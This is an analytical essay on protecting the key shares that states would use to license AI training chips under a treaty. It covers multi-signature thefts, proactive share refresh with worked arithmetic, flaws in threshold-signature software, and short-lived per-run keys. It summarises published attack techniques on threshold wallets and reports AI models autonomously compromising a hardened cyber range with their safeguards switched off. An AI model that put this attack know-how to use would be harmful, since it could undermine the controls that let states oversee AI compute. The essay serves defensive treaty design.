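On February 21, 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the largest such theft up to that time, without stealing any of the signers' keys. The money was in a "cold" wallet, kept offline for security. Moving it took at least three signatures, according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025). The signers prepared and reviewed each transfer on a website run by an outside supplier, Safe{Wallet}.

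According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, North Korean hackers had deceived one of the supplier's developers earlier that month. They used the developer's computer to reach the supplier's systems and altered the website in a way that affected only Bybit. The signers approved what looked like a routine transfer to the usual destination, but their devices signed a different message. The signers realized something was wrong only after the money had gone.

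The message the signers signed replaced the program that decided which of the wallet's transactions were valid. The new program let the thieves take everything without further signatures. In a licensing system, the equivalent would be a firmware update that replaces the list of signers.

The signers had another chance to catch the fraud on the hardware device that held the key, but according to an expert quoted by Communications of the ACM, they approved the transaction without checking its full details there. Rivas and colleagues agree that the signers trusted the website, but show that checking would have been difficult. The device would have displayed strings of code, and the clearest warning was a change in the type of operation. Bybit had legitimately approved an operation of the same type in January, so even someone who noticed the change might have let it pass.

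Treaty officials could have even less information to judge a request by. A licence for one of Petrie's security blocks responds to a random number, from which a person can't tell who owns the chip or where it is. A state would need a separate way to connect the number with a registered chip. If every state relied on the same website or database for this, anyone who altered it could get states to use their genuine shares to sign for the wrong chips. Refreshing the shares frequently wouldn't help against this attack, because no share leaves its holder.

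The Wilson Center suggests simulating a transaction before signing it, checking the raw data through another channel, and delaying large transfers so that someone can review them. All three safeguards seem practical for rule changes, which would be rare. Delays would be harder to apply to the constant stream of licences, so officials would presumably approve a batch of chips, and software would have to check that each licence was for a chip in that batch.

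### How separate were the holders?

The number of signatures required was often a poor guide to the number of break-ins a thief needed.

| Case | Needed | What the thieves obtained | Time before anyone noticed | What undermined separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 1967–85 | one key list for each period | a continuing supply of lists | over 17 years | many people could copy a complete list |
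| Microsoft, 2023 | one key | one key | at least a month of use | many organizations trusted one company's key |
| Ronin, 2022 | 5 of 9 | four keys and the use of a fifth | six days | one company ran four validators and could use the fifth |
| Harmony, 2022 | 2 of 5 | two keys | less than a day | not established |
| Bybit, 2025 | at least 3 signatures | valid signatures on a false message | until the money had gone | all the signers trusted one website |

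At Ronin, the intruders needed to enter only one company's network to satisfy a five-of-nine rule. At Bybit, they entered the supplier's systems and showed every signer the same false page, so requiring more signers would have made no difference.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that a thief has a 10% chance of stealing any one of five shares within a year, and that success against one state makes success against another no more likely. The chance of getting at least three is

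10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that the thief finds one flaw that exposes all five shares, perhaps in a security module that every state has bought. The chance of getting a quorum rises to about 5.8%. Requiring all five shares instead of three would reduce it only to 5.0%, because the same flaw exposes the extra shares too. When holders have a weakness in common, negotiators may gain more by removing it than by arguing over how many shares to require.

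Governments already rely on some of the same suppliers. Storm-0558 read mail from the US State and Commerce departments, and its victims also included organizations in Britain, because all of them trusted tokens from one American company. The Board's report says industry links the same group to a 2011 theft from the security company RSA. The thieves took the secret keys behind RSA's SecurID login codes, which tens of millions of people used. If a supplier keeps its customers' secrets, a thief can steal all of them from one place, so states should at least generate their shares themselves.

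The multi-signature design makes it easier for states to use different hardware and software, since one state could use a domestic security module and another a foreign one, with software written by different people. In the threshold-signature design, the states may well end up sharing one implementation of the joint protocol. They could write several compatible versions, but each would need its own expert review, and mistakes in cryptographic software are easy to make.

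Negotiators could test a proposed arrangement by finding the smallest set of people, companies or machines whose compromise would produce m signatures. For Ronin, that set was one company. The set can also change without a change to the formal rule, as it did when Axie DAO lent out its signature to cope with a busy month. States would be tempted by similar favours, such as when one state's signing machine failed and an ally offered to run it temporarily.

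### Does AI make simultaneous theft easier?

Stealing several well-guarded shares at once has presumably required several teams of scarce experts. AI systems can now do much of that work. The strongest evidence so far comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026). The range, a simulated network for practising attacks, was hardened, and its builders had not deliberately planted a way in. Both OpenAI models took it over without human help in every run they completed, and they did original security research along the way. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

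Progress has been quick. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded on the same network. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an easier 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in six of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

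The Institute's test conditions favoured the attacker. The Institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. A state attacking a treaty could also use a model without safeguards, either its own or a stolen one, and an insider could supply the extra access. The absence of defenders is the biggest difference from an attack on a key share, since an agency guarding one would surely watch its network. The test doesn't show how often the models would have been caught.

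OpenAI uses the label "Critical" for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general instruction. The Institute thought its result supported that rating for both models. If the rating is right, the price of an attempt no longer protects a quorum. At $168 a run, one run against each of five states would cost $840, though preparing for real targets would cost far more.

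If a thief gets slightly better at stealing each state's share, the chance of stealing enough shares for a quorum can rise sharply. In the earlier example with independent shares, raising the chance of stealing each share from 10% to 30% raises the chance of getting three of five from 0.9% to about 16%. AI may also make the thefts less independent than this calculation assumes, by making it easier to find a flaw in equipment that several states use.

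The shares used for licensing would be more exposed than the shares of a long-term key. A licensing machine that signs around the clock has to accept outside requests, and an AI intruder could follow the same path. Long-term shares could stay in a safe, disconnected from any network, where no software could reach them directly. But the keys to the Bybit wallet were also kept offline, and the thieves corrupted the system that prepared messages for signing. An AI intruder could wait until officials took out the long-term shares to approve an update, then do the same.

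States can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, but each state controls only its own defences, and a thief can choose the weakest targets. Under a three-of-five rule, a thief could steal the three shares needed from other states even if two governments had excellent security. Those two would therefore have good reason to help the others test their defences, though it may feel odd to strengthen a rival's network.

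### How closely do bridges and navies resemble a treaty?

These cases are evidence of how a treaty key could be stolen, but we can't use them to estimate how often that would happen. They include only discovered thefts, and nobody has counted the thefts that remain secret or the keys that stayed safe.

The two bridges relied on a quorum to guard something valuable against hostile states, as a scheme for authorizing AI training would, but their security was probably worse than a government's would be. The Wilson Center describes an industry full of fast-growing startups that may treat security as an afterthought. A state that already protects nuclear codes should do better than a game developer. But thieves could take only money from the bridges, and the ability to train a frontier model in secret might attract a much larger effort to steal the keys.

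Thieves of licensing keys may also need to stay hidden for longer than bridge thieves. The Ronin thieves needed only two transactions, so discovery within a week hardly mattered. A secret training run could need fresh licences for months, and its organizers would have to hide the theft all that time unless the other states had no way to make chips reject the stolen key. The theft would be easier to hide in one respect, because forged licences leave no empty account for a customer to complain about.

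The Navy's case shows that a wealthy state with elaborate procedures can still have its keys stolen for years. But the Navy had to distribute the same settings to ships all over the world, while a treaty share might need only a few dozen custodians. If the share never leaves its security module, someone like Walker couldn't photograph it and would have to copy a backup or get the module to sign, as the Ronin thieves did with Axie DAO's validator. Bribery would work on a custodian as well as it did on Walker, and a rival government could pay more than the KGB did.

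Microsoft's key is the closest match for a licensing share in daily use. It sat in an online system that signed permissions automatically, and machines around the world accepted those permissions without checking who had issued them. Microsoft had far more money and expertise than the operators of either bridge, but Storm-0558 still stole its key. A quorum would have forced Storm-0558 to steal several such keys, but only if the other keys had been stored elsewhere and under different management.

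Rival governments would probably be more independent of each other than Sky Mavis and Axie DAO were, because they distrust one another and few would let another state sign for them. But close allies often share equipment and networks, so three allies that a treaty counts as independent holders might in effect share one security system. Even rivals would have to agree on a format for licences and a register of chips, and the cheapest way to do that would be for every state to install the same software.

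## Does refreshing the shares stop a patient thief?

A thief who needs three shares can steal them at different times, perhaps one through an intrusion this year and two from bribed officials much later, because a copied share stays useful for as long as the original does. In the threshold-signature design, states can shorten that time by refreshing their shares of the joint key. The thief then has to collect a whole quorum within one *epoch*, the period between two refreshes. This is a strong defence against gradual theft if the states erase their old shares and no single flaw exposes several shares at once. It doesn't help if a thief has already collected a quorum.

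### A thief who moves from state to state

The theory began with computer viruses. *How To Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) describes an attacker who places a limited number of pebbles on machines in a network. The attacker can read the whole memory of any machine with a pebble on it and control what it does. After each round the attacker can move the pebbles, and so may eventually corrupt every machine, but never more at once than there are pebbles. Earlier protocols covered only attackers who corrupted a limited number of machines over the system's entire life.

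When the attacker leaves a machine, the machine restarts with clean software and fresh random numbers, because an attacker who had copied the old random numbers could predict everything the machine did next. Ostrovsky and Yung showed that a network can keep a secret from this "mobile adversary" if the attacker never holds more than a certain fraction of the machines, and if the machines keep exchanging messages and erase their old data. They considered the case hopeless if the attacker took over machines faster than they recovered.

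For key shares, a pebble would be an intrusion or a bribed official in one state. Removing the pebble means ending the thief's access, which a refresh alone doesn't do.

### How a refresh works

*Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) gave a practical protocol for long-lived keys. If a secret has to last five years and the holders refresh their shares weekly, a thief has to steal enough shares within one week instead of over five years.

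The protocol works by sharing out the number zero. Adding zero to a key doesn't change it, but adding a random share of zero to each fragment changes the fragments. Suppose three states share the key 7 under a two-of-three rule, again modulo 17. The line 7 + 3x gives them the shares 10, 13 and 16, and States 1 and 2 can recover the key as 2·10 − 13 = 7. A refresh then goes as follows:

1. Each state secretly picks a random line that passes through zero. State 1 picks 4x, State 2 picks 6x and State 3 picks 12x.
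2. Each state encrypts and sends to every other state the value of its line at that state's number. State 2 receives 8 from State 1 and 7 from State 3 (12·2 = 24, which leaves 7), and keeps 12 from its own line.
3. Each state checks the values it received and announces that it accepts them, or accuses the sender.
4. Each state adds the values to its old share. State 2 gets 13 + 8 + 12 + 7 = 40, which leaves 6.
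5. Each state erases its old share and all the values it used.

The three lines add up to 22x, which is 5x modulo 17, so the new shares, 15, 6 and 14, lie on the line 7 + 8x. States 1 and 2 can still recover the key, because 2·15 − 6 = 24, which is 7 modulo 17. A thief who copied State 1's share before the refresh and State 2's share after it gets 2·10 − 6 = 14, which is the wrong key. The thief can't correct the error, because each of the 17 possible slopes of the combined refresh line would give a different key.

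A malicious state could wreck the key by using a line that doesn't pass through zero, so each state publishes a commitment that lets the others check its line. For example, with small numbers, State 1 uses the line 4x and publishes the remainder of 64⁴ after division by 103, which is 61. The powers of 64 repeat every 17 steps modulo 103, which matches the arithmetic of the shares. State 2 receives the value 8 and checks that 64⁸ and 61² leave the same remainder, which is 13. If State 1 had used the line 4x + 1, State 2 would have received 9, and the check would have failed because 64⁹ leaves 8. With numbers of realistic size, nobody can work out the line from the commitment.

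State 2 might also lie about what another state sent it. The accused state can then reveal the value it sent and prove that it matches the encrypted message everyone has seen. Once the honest states know who cheated, they leave the cheat's line out of the sum and call for someone to clean up its machine.

A similar method restores a share that a fire or a saboteur has destroyed. If State 3 loses its share, 14, States 1 and 2 disguise theirs by adding random lines that are zero at position 3 instead of position 0. Suppose those lines add up to 4(x − 3). State 1 then sends 15 − 8 = 7, and State 2 sends 6 − 4 = 2. State 3 extends the line through these values to position 3 and gets −3, which is 14 modulo 17, without learning either of the other shares. As long as the states make such repairs, a saboteur also has to destroy n − m + 1 shares within a single epoch.

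### How much does it reduce the risk?

Suppose a thief has a 5% chance each year of copying any one share of a three-of-five key, and each theft is independent of the others. Without refresh, the chance of losing a particular share within ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40.1%. The chance of losing at least three is

10 × 0.401³ × 0.599² + 5 × 0.401⁴ × 0.599 + 0.401⁵ ≈ 32%.

With a yearly refresh, the thief must steal three shares in the same year. The same formula with 5% in place of 40.1% gives a chance of about 0.116% a year, or 1 − (1 − 0.00116)¹⁰ ≈ 1.2% over ten years.

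A member state that wants to cheat needs only two of the other four shares. Its chance of getting two within ten years is about 53% without refresh and 13% with a yearly refresh. Treaty drafters who relied on the 1.2% figure would therefore badly underestimate the danger from member states.

Shorter epochs reduce the risk from an outsider more than the risk from a member. An outsider has to steal three shares within one epoch, so refreshing monthly instead of yearly cuts the risk more than a hundredfold. A member has to steal only two, so the same change cuts it about tenfold.

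Independence between the shares matters more than any of this. The last two columns of the table add a 1% yearly chance that one flaw exposes all five shares at once.

| Refresh | Outsider | Member | Outsider, with shared flaw | Member, with shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 32% | 53% | 38% | 57% |
| Yearly | 1.2% | 13% | 10.6% | 21.5% |
| Monthly | 0.01% | 1.3% | 9.6% | 10.7% |

The flaw alone gives a thief a 9.6% chance of success over ten years, and no refresh schedule can bring the total risk below that. Once states refresh monthly, switching to daily refreshes would barely reduce the risk, but buying their equipment from different suppliers would reduce it a great deal.

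The calculation also assumes that each thief takes one share and leaves. An intruder who stays inside a state's system receives each new share as the state computes it. Walker and Whitworth defeated the Navy's regular changes of settings in the same way. If every successful intruder stayed permanently, the outsider's chance over ten years would be 32% however often the states refreshed. *Mobile Proactive Secret Sharing* (Schultz, 2007) describes "lie-in-wait" attacks, in which compromised machines behave perfectly until the attacker has enough of them, and concludes that operators have to replace machines periodically even when nothing seems wrong. Under a treaty, states would presumably also have to periodically replace the people who look after the machines.

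Boneh, Partap and Rotem, in *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures*, suggest that refresh could have made the Ronin theft harder. This seems doubtful, because those thieves got all five signatures through one company and didn't need to collect shares over several epochs. Refresh is better suited to stopping the thief in the paper's introductory example, who corrupts one signer every week.

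Refreshing the shares should also help against slow leaks from signing machines. Under a three-of-five rule, a thief relying on leaks alone needs about 85 bits from each share. A share that leaked one new bit a day would reach that total in under three months, but bits learned about an old share don't help the thief work out the new one. Monthly refreshes would keep the thief well short of 85 bits, unless the refresh itself leaked more than ordinary signing.

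### Old shares have to disappear

These benefits depend on the states erasing their old shares. An old share remains a correct point on the old line, and two old shares from the same epoch still give the key 7. If each state archived its past shares, a thief could break into three states in three different years and find the first year's share in each, which would bring the risk back to 32%.

Ostrovsky and Yung said that protection is impossible without erasure. In *Proactive Secret Sharing without Erasures*, Cojocaru, Kiayias and colleagues (2026) confirm this for ordinary computers and note that in practice it is hard to be sure anything has been erased. They also show that quantum computers could in theory remove the need for erasure, even if the holders exchanged only non-quantum messages. That won't help states that must manage their shares with existing equipment.

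Old shares are most likely to survive in backups. An agency that follows Petrie's advice and keeps several encrypted copies in different places has to find and replace every copy at each refresh. If it misses one, the damage may not show for years. States could instead keep fewer backups and rely on one another to restore a lost share. This works under a three-of-five rule as long as three shares survive, so it would cover a fire in one capital but perhaps not a war. It can't work under a five-of-five rule, because four states don't have enough information to rebuild the fifth share.

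A state also can't easily prove that it has erased an old share. Inspectors could watch officials destroy a storage device, but they couldn't rule out an earlier copy. A sealed module that never releases its share would be better evidence, if the other states trusted its manufacturer.

### Messages that a thief can read later

States send each other secret values during a refresh, and a thief who can read those values can update a stolen share. In the small example, suppose a thief copies State 2's original share, 13, and the key that decrypts State 2's messages. The thief records all the encrypted traffic during the refresh and reads the 8 and the 7 that the other states send to State 2. The thief then lacks only the 12 that State 2 took from its own line.

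In the next epoch the thief breaks into State 1 and copies its new share, 15, and its decryption key. The thief uses that decryption key to read the recorded message in which State 2 sent State 1 the value 6. A line through zero that reaches 6 at position 1 reaches 12 at position 2, so the thief can now repeat State 2's sum and get State 2's new share, 6. The thief can then compute the shared key from the two new shares, despite never having had access to both states in the same epoch.

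To prevent this, Herzberg and colleagues have each holder create new communication keys at the start of every refresh and sign the new public key with the old private key. A thief who has copied the old private key can sign a false replacement. But the real holder will also announce a new key, and two conflicting announcements with valid signatures prove that someone has broken in. The method assumes that the thief can't block the real holder's announcement.

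In *Proactive Secret Sharing with Constant Communication*, Hemenway Falk, Noble and Rabin recommend giving each holder a small signing device, similar to the ones in smartphones. An intruder can make the device sign things during a break-in but can't extract its key, so the holder can set up safe channels again once the intruder has gone. This would suit states quite well, because their ordinary security modules can sign a new communication key even if they can't compute partial threshold signatures.

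### Who has to take part

A three-of-five key needs three states to sign a licence, but a refresh may need more. The protocol of Herzberg and colleagues tolerates up to m − 1 faulty holders, provided they are fewer than half of the total. For a three-of-five key, that means two, and an absent state counts as one of them. If one state boycotts the refresh, the protocol can withstand only one compromised state among the remaining four. The guarantee doesn't cover four-of-five or five-of-five keys.

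Later protocols allow higher thresholds, but Kondi, Magri and colleagues write in *Proactive Threshold Wallets With Offline Devices* that earlier work required either an honest majority to take part or everyone to come online. They point out that bringing so many holders online together is inconvenient and makes it more likely that several are compromised at once. This would be a particular problem for long-term keys. A state might keep its share of such a key in a safe and use it only a few times a year, but each refresh would require taking it out and bringing it online again.

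*Refresh When You Wake Up* (Kondi, Magri and colleagues, 2019) describes a protocol in which any two holders of a two-of-n key can refresh the shares while the other holders are offline and catch up later. The holders must agree on whether the refresh succeeded before they erase anything. If one deletes its old share and another, believing the refresh failed, keeps its own, the key may be lost. The protocol therefore ties each refresh to a signature that appears on a public ledger, so every holder can see whether to switch. The protocol added 14% and 24% to the computation in two existing signing systems.

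This doesn't extend to a three-of-five treaty. The same researchers proved that, for general thresholds, a bare quorum can't guarantee agreement on erasure when all but one of its members may be dishonest, even with a public ledger. A safe refresh therefore requires more cooperation among states than issuing a licence does.

An attacker can also cut states off from each other by delaying their messages. Many protocols assume that messages arrive within a known time, so they treat a state as absent if its messages are late. *APSS*, by Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse, describes a refresh that doesn't depend on such timing and is harder to disrupt. But the total number of states must be more than three times the number compromised, so a group would need at least seven states to withstand two break-ins.

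A political crisis could do the same damage as a network attack. If states stop cooperating on refreshes for two years, the epoch lasts two years, probably when they are trying hardest to steal one another's shares. A treaty could limit this by making licences depend on recent refreshes, but then a boycott of the refreshes would also stop the chips.

### Faulty refresh software

The mathematics assumes that every state runs a correct program. *Attacks to deployed threshold signatures* (Aumasson and Shlomovitz, 2020) reported flaws in software used by large organizations, including major cryptocurrency exchanges. One flaw, called "Forget-and-Forgive" in *Attacking Threshold Wallets* (Aumasson and Shlomovits, 2021), let an attacker exploit the refresh itself.

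In the flawed program, a holder overwrote its old share if it received valid values, but stopped and kept the old share if it received an invalid one. A single malicious participant could send valid values to some holders and invalid ones to the rest. In a three-of-five group, two honest states might end up with new shares and two with old ones. Neither pair could sign alone, but the malicious state would have both an old and a new share and could complete either pair. It could make the key unusable or demand payment. In some cases, an outsider who could alter network messages could do the same.

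The repair, described in BNB Chain's *tss-lib v1.1.0*, added a final round in which each participant must receive a confirmation from every other new holder before saving anything. Kudelski Security's *Audit of ING's Threshold ECDSA Library* (2021) then found that this could fail too. In its example, four parties with a threshold of three admit a fifth, who sends a confirmation to two of them and a refusal to the other two. The first two discard their old shares and the other two discard their new ones, so the newcomer again controls the key.

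The defence is a channel on which everyone provably sees the same message, which states would have to build themselves. They could also keep their old shares until the new ones had produced a test signature. This would give a thief more time to find both sets, but a few extra minutes of exposure seem better than losing a key that the factory has fixed in millions of chips.

Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) describes another way for one participant to ruin a key. If State 1 contributed a curve such as 4x + x² while the others used lines, two shares would no longer be enough to sign. If the curve's degree were high enough, even all the holders together couldn't sign. A program can prevent this by counting the published commitments, but ten programs for creating joint keys, including the reference version of FROST, didn't. The firm found no vulnerable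 program for redistributing existing keys, but warned that most published methods of one common type would allow the attack during redistribution.

The opposite mistake can weaken a key without breaking it. GitHub's *frost-core* (2025), a security advisory, warns that the Zcash Foundation's FROST software let users start a refresh with a lower threshold than the key's real one. Doing so didn't change the threshold, but it could make the shares less secure, and the maintainers hadn't determined by how much.

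A faulty refresh could let a patient thief recover the key. If states refresh a three-of-five key by adding straight lines instead of parabolas, the coefficient of x² never changes. A thief who steals shares from States 1 and 2 in one epoch and States 3 and 4 in the next then has four equations in four unknowns, enough to solve for the key. A proper refresh would have made those four shares useless. The update prevents this mistake but doesn't repair keys already refreshed this way, so the advisory recommends moving to a new key. States couldn't do that if the chips had a fixed public key.

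Other flaws let a thief skip the patient approach. Makriyannis, Yomtov and Galansky (2023) found attacks on popular protocols for splitting ECDSA keys, the type that Petrie's security blocks use. One corrupted participant could extract the whole key during ordinary signing, after a million signatures in one case and 16 in another. At the 23,000 signatures a second that Petrie's estimate implies, a million would take about 43 seconds. The security company Verichains reported that nearly all implementations of this kind were vulnerable to key extraction, despite several audits, and that its own attack left no trace.

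These findings don't mean that every threshold system is insecure, and programmers can fix known flaws. But such flaws are another reason for states not to all use the same implementation. The theory can also have flaws. Nikov, Nikova and Preneel (2007), in *On Proactive Verifiable Secret Sharing Schemes*, described attacks on refresh methods that were supposed to be secure against attackers with unlimited computing power.

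### When a state joins or leaves

An ordinary refresh keeps the same holders and threshold. *Resharing* can change both, still without a new public key. *PIVOT* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2026) sets out the usual method. Each member of an old quorum multiplies its share by its weight, so that the results add up to the key, and then secret-shares its result among the new holders. Each new holder adds up what it receives to get its new share.

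Suppose the three states with shares 15, 6 and 14 want to admit a fourth and require three signatures in future. State 1 multiplies its share by 2 to get 30, and State 2 multiplies its share by −1 to get −6. These are 13 and 11 modulo 17. State 1 shares out 13 with the curve 13 + 2x + x², and State 2 shares out 11 with the curve 11 + 6x + 3x². The curves add up to 7 + 8x + 4x² modulo 17, so the four states' new shares are 2, 5, 16 and 1. Any three of these shares give the key, 7, and nobody has to reconstruct it to make the change.

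Handing a departing state's share to its successor would be simpler, but then both would have it. Schultz warns that a careless transfer can reveal the secret if the old and new groups together contain too many compromised members. With proper resharing, a thief cannot combine old shares with new ones, even with m − 1 shares from the old group and one fewer than the new threshold from the new group.

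*Dynamic-FROST*, by Cimatti, De Sclavis and colleagues, combines resharing with FROST signatures. One of its examples is a group of institutions that approves entries in a shared ledger. If the group changed its public key whenever its membership changed, every participant would have to update its software. The case for keeping the public key is stronger with AI chips, because some of them could never accept a new one.

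An expelled state keeps its old share, and the others cannot cancel it. Blockchain Commons' *Resharing Shares* gives the example of Alice and Bob, who remove Eve from a two-of-three group and bring in Carol. Eve's old share is useless if Alice and Bob both delete theirs, but if Bob secretly keeps his, he and Eve can still sign without Alice or Carol.

Under a three-of-five rule, an expelled state would need two more old shares, which it could get from allies that hadn't deleted theirs, from forgotten backups, or from thefts before it left. A long notice period for leaving the treaty would give a departing state time to collect them. The remaining states could refresh as soon as a member gave notice and again when it left, so that shares stolen before the notice would be less useful. But if the departing state took part in the first refresh, it would get a new share and could start collecting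 again.

Raising the threshold has the same weakness. In the example, the new rule requires three signatures, but anyone who has both old shares, 15 and 6, can still recover the key, 7. States that move from two signatures to three after a scare are protected only if enough of the old shares are gone.

Resharing also gives a quorum a power that the treaty's drafters may not have intended. Any m holders can redistribute the key among themselves and leave out the rest, and the chips can't detect this because they have only the joint public key. Aarne and Petrie suggest that changes to the rules might need unanimous consent. If the states share a threshold key for licences, the chips can't enforce that requirement for changes in who holds the shares.

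### A quorum stolen within one epoch

Once a thief has m shares from the same epoch, refresh is too late. The thief who copied 10 and 13 has already calculated the key, 7, which is still the key now that the states hold 15, 6 and 14. Boneh and colleagues explain that such a thief can go on signing in every later epoch, because the public key stays the same and the device that checks a signature can't determine when it was made. This is true even of their own schemes, whose signatures identify the signers.

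What states should do after a break-in therefore depends on how many shares they have lost. If they know that a thief has copied only one share of a three-of-five key, an immediate refresh makes that share worthless. If the thief might have three, the states have to replace the key itself. They may not know which is true, just as Microsoft didn't know how its key had leaked, and a refresh would be cheaper and less embarrassing. But if the thief already had three shares, the states could believe they had dealt with the theft while the thief could still issue unlimited licences.

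In the multi-signature design, the states have no joint key to refresh, and a state can't change its own key without giving the chips a new public key. A thief can collect one state's key this year and another's in five years, and the top row of the table applies throughout. Boneh and colleagues report that companies that guard digital assets with signer-identifying schemes face the same problem. These companies regenerate all their shares and register a new public key, but the cost limits how often they do it.

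A state could still split its own private key among several machines at home and refresh those pieces without changing its public key. A thief would then have to break into several of that state's machines in one epoch to steal its key. But a thief who succeeded could sign for that state for as long as chips accepted the matching public key.

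## Do keys made for one run or one period limit the damage?

A thief who steals a quorum of key shares can license any amount of computation for as long as chips accept the key. States can reduce both the amount and the time by signing licences with keys that work for only one training run or one month. But they still need a long-term key to certify each new one, and chips need a reliable way to check whether a key has expired.

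### A key for one training run

States create a *per-run key* for a single training run. The holders of the long-term key sign a certificate containing the new public key, a list of chips, a limit on computation and an end date. The long-term shares can then go back into storage, and the per-run key signs the licences. Before accepting a licence, a chip checks that:

1. a quorum of the long-term key's holders signed the certificate;
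2. its own number is on the list;
3. the end date hasn't passed;
4. the licence wouldn't take the chip's total above the limit;
5. the per-run key's signature fits the licence, and the licence answers the chip's current random number.

Dodis, Katz and colleagues (2003), in *Strong Key-Insulated Signature Schemes*, note that people already widely use certificates in which a long-term key signs each period's short-lived key. They prove that a thief who steals the short-lived keys for every period except one still can't sign for the remaining period, provided the long-term key is safe. They stress that the certificate must state the period as well as the key, because otherwise a thief could reuse an old certificate later.

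Suppose the states approve a run on 100,000 chips for 90 days. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, each chip completes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ cycles in that time, so the certificate sets that as the limit. The long-term key signs once, while the per-run key signs about 2,300 times a second at the rate Petrie assumes.

The table compares theft of the per-run quorum on day 60 with theft of the long-term quorum. It assumes that a million chips trust the long-term key and that each chip works for five more years.

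| | Per-run quorum, stolen on day 60 | Long-term quorum |
|---|---|---|
| Chips the thief can license | the 100,000 on the list | all one million |
| Time left | 30 days | five years |
| Most computation | 3 million chip-days | 1.8 billion chip-days |
| Can certify new keys | no | yes |

The long-term quorum is worth about 600 times as much by this measure, which understates the difference because the states had already approved the 3 million chip-days. Stealing the per-run key therefore adds no computation to what they expected. The theft matters only if they decide to stop the run early, because an operator with the stolen key could continue it until day 90.

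Per-run shares are also easier to look after. States don't need backups, since they can certify a new key if a fire destroys the old one. A forgotten copy becomes useless after the end date. States could also set a lower threshold for licences than for certificates, perhaps two of five instead of four of five, so that a broken machine in one capital didn't interrupt the run.

A list of 100,000 chip identity numbers, at 16 bytes each, would fill 1.6 megabytes, far too much for a tiny security block to process. The certificate could instead contain one fingerprint of the whole list, computed as a tree of hashes. Each chip would then need only 17 hashes, or 544 bytes, to check that its number is on the list. One variant of Petrie's block has an identity number, but the main version doesn't, so per-run keys would require changes to the design before the chips were made.

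Petrie and Aarne describe a firmer way to enforce such a list. Chips in a flexHEG cluster would encrypt their traffic so that only approved chips could read it, which would stop an operator from adding unlisted chips to the run. They also note that a developer can get around any limit on a single run by saving the model at the end and continuing training in a "new" run. To counter this, they propose delaying outside data before it can enter a run. If each run stopped at 10²⁶ operations and the delay were three months, they estimate that reaching 10²⁷ would take at least 30 months.

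### Separate batches and single licences

Petrie suggests a simpler way to limit the damage from a theft, which is to use different authorization keys for different batches of chips. If a million chips came in ten equal batches, a thief with a quorum of one batch's key shares could license 100,000 chips. That is as many as in the example above, but the stolen key would work for the chips' whole lives. In return, batch keys need no certificates, lists or end dates.

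Each state would probably keep its ten shares in the same vault, so one burglary could expose them all. Batch keys would help more if a single signing machine leaked its share, or if the states kept the shares for different batches in different places. They would also limit sabotage, because destroying one key would disable only one batch.

A stolen licence is even more limited, since it gives a single allowance on the one block whose random number it was signed for. An intruder who takes over the signing machines for an hour, but can't copy the shares, can sign only for random numbers that chips have already produced. A thief who has the key can also sign for numbers produced later.

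### Licences that outlast a change of policy

Short-lived keys are less useful if owners have already saved enough licences to keep running their chips. Under Petrie's older firmware design, an owner with twelve unused weekly licences could run a chip for almost three months after the states stopped issuing new ones. Petrie proposes that chips send signed reports of which licences they have used, and that regulators issue more only when the old ones are used up.

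An end date would also make saved licences useless after that date. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests including one in each licence, along with the chip's identity. It notes that owners could use a physical drive to bring licences to chips that have no internet connection.

Security blocks prevent owners from saving licences for later, but owners might still be able to build up a reserve of allowance by loading many licences in a row and then keeping the power on. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a model for governing AI agents, includes a hardware maximum that no licence can exceed. To prevent this build-up, such a maximum would have to apply to the total stored allowance. It couldn't be very low, or a brief network failure would stop legitimate work.

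Expiry may not stop a chip completely, either. Ansari describes a design from the research organization RAND in which a chip without a valid licence runs at 1% of its normal performance. The 100,000 chips in the example would still match the performance of 1,000 chips at full speed.

Some permissions might be permanent on purpose. To guard against abuse by governments, Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could always allow certain workloads once particular authorities had approved them, such as running a model those authorities had found safe. But if a thief forged such an approval, the states couldn't undo it by changing their policy.

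### The long-term key comes out of storage more often

Every new run needs a certificate signed with the long-term shares, so officials in at least m states have to take out their shares at about the same time, perhaps on a date that many people know in advance. A thief could wait for that date and try to copy the shares, or could alter the message being signed, as the Bybit thieves did. A thief who put their own public key into the certificate could take over the run's licences, and one who also altered the certificate's list and limits could extend them to other chips.

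Certificates are at least easier to check than licences. Each contains one key, one limit, one date and the fingerprint of one list. Officials in different capitals could compare these in person or over a separate line, which would be impossible for 2,300 licences a second.

States can compare how often to issue new certificates using the table, which shows the average loss in chip-years for each year of operation. In this hypothetical example, they keep renewing permission for the same 100,000 chips. Thieves have a 5% chance each year of stealing the short-lived quorum, and on average half of the certificate's life is left when they do. Each signing session also has a one-in-10,000 chance of giving thieves the long-term quorum, and with it a million chips for five years.

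| New certificate | Loss from short-lived keys | Loss from signing sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 2,500 | 500 | 3,000 |
| Every six months | 1,250 | 1,000 | 2,250 |
| Every three months | 625 | 2,000 | 2,625 |
| Every month | 208 | 6,000 | 6,208 |
| Every day | 7 | 182,500 | 182,507 |

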